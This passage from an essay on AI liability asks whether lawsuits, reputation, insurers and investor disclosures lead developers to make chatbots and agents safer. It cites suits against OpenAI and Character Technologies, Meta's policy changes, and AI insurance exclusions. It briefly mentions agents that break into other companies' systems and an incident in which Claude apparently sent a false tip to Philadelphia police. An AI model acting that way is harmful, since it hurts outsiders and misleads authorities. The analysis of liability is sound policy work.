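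Jacob and Shapira's argument is therefore more convincing for chatbots that harm their own users than for agents that harm outsiders. Parents may cancel a subscription after reading what a chatbot wrote to somebody else's child. An agent that breaks into another company's systems could also frighten customers, because the break-in suggests that the developer can't control what it sells. But if customers conclude only that the model is very good at hacking, the publicity might help sales. Reputation is least reliable as a substitute for liability when the victims are outsiders, who have the best case for strict liability.

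### Chatbot makers after the lawsuits

Chatbot companies have announced many safety changes soon after being sued. OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued it, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also said that it would add parental controls, which it launched on 29 September. In October it said that, by its own measurements, a new version of its model gave 65–80% fewer unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental health.

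OpenAI's response is hard to attribute to the lawsuit alone, because the company was also under other pressure. On 4 August, three weeks before the lawsuit, it announced reminders to take breaks and work on detecting distress. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protected children from chatbots, and a Senate committee heard from bereaved parents. The speed of OpenAI's first announcement after the lawsuit also suggests that some of the work had begun earlier, though the lawsuit may have brought it forward.

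Character Technologies acted more drastically, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. This reduces the company's activity as well as increasing its care, and economists doubt that negligence law can produce such reductions. But the lawsuit may not explain the decision. The mother in *Garcia* had sued a year earlier, the company itself mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for children the day before the announcement.

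Meta offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers. The report and subsequent questions from senators produced a change much like OpenAI's without a comparable lawsuit over a death.

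The false tip to the Philadelphia police caused almost no loss, so liability could hardly have been the reason for the changes Anthropic made after it in 2026. But the company had an obvious interest in good relations with the government agencies whose sites Claude had used.

Three or four companies are too few for the kind of comparison that Galasso and Luo made with 45. Announcements also do not show how much a firm spent or what it would have done without the lawsuits. The evidence shows at most that lawsuits added to the pressure for child-safety features, probably by attracting attention as well as by threatening damages. Lawsuits give developers much less reason to look for unknown tendencies in their systems, because a family can usually sue only after one of those tendencies has hurt someone.

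### Insurers and investors

Insurers have started to separate AI from other business risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026.

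One concern is that many claims could arrive at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Texas drillers rarely posed this problem, because a blowout at one well did not make the others fail.

An insurance exclusion gives a deployer more reason to be careful, because it must pay for accidents itself. But if the deployer is small, the exclusion may only mean that the victim cannot collect. The exclusion also removes an insurer that might have insisted on better testing.

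Other insurers sell cover made for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. In the company's example, a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This combination resembles the Texas scheme, in which safer firms could get cover for less.

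Armilla's policy is better suited to failures whose rate someone has measured than to a tendency nobody has found, because the assessment would have missed that tendency too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. A developer that insures itself still has an incentive to prevent accidents whose damages it can afford to pay, but no outside insurer checks its tests before covering it.

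Microsoft and Alphabet both warn investors in their annual reports that harm from AI could lead to legal claims and damage their reputations. These warnings show that the companies' lawyers have thought about the risk, but they are weak evidence of what engineers do about it. Companies have a legal reason to list every serious danger, since investors who lose money may sue over one that was left out.

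A company's accounts can be more informative than its warnings. Akey and Appel read the 1997 filings of more than 900 listed companies and found that 30% had set money aside for future environmental costs. American accounting rules require this only when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Harm from an unknown tendency in a model meets neither condition, so investors would normally see it in the accounts only after it had happened.
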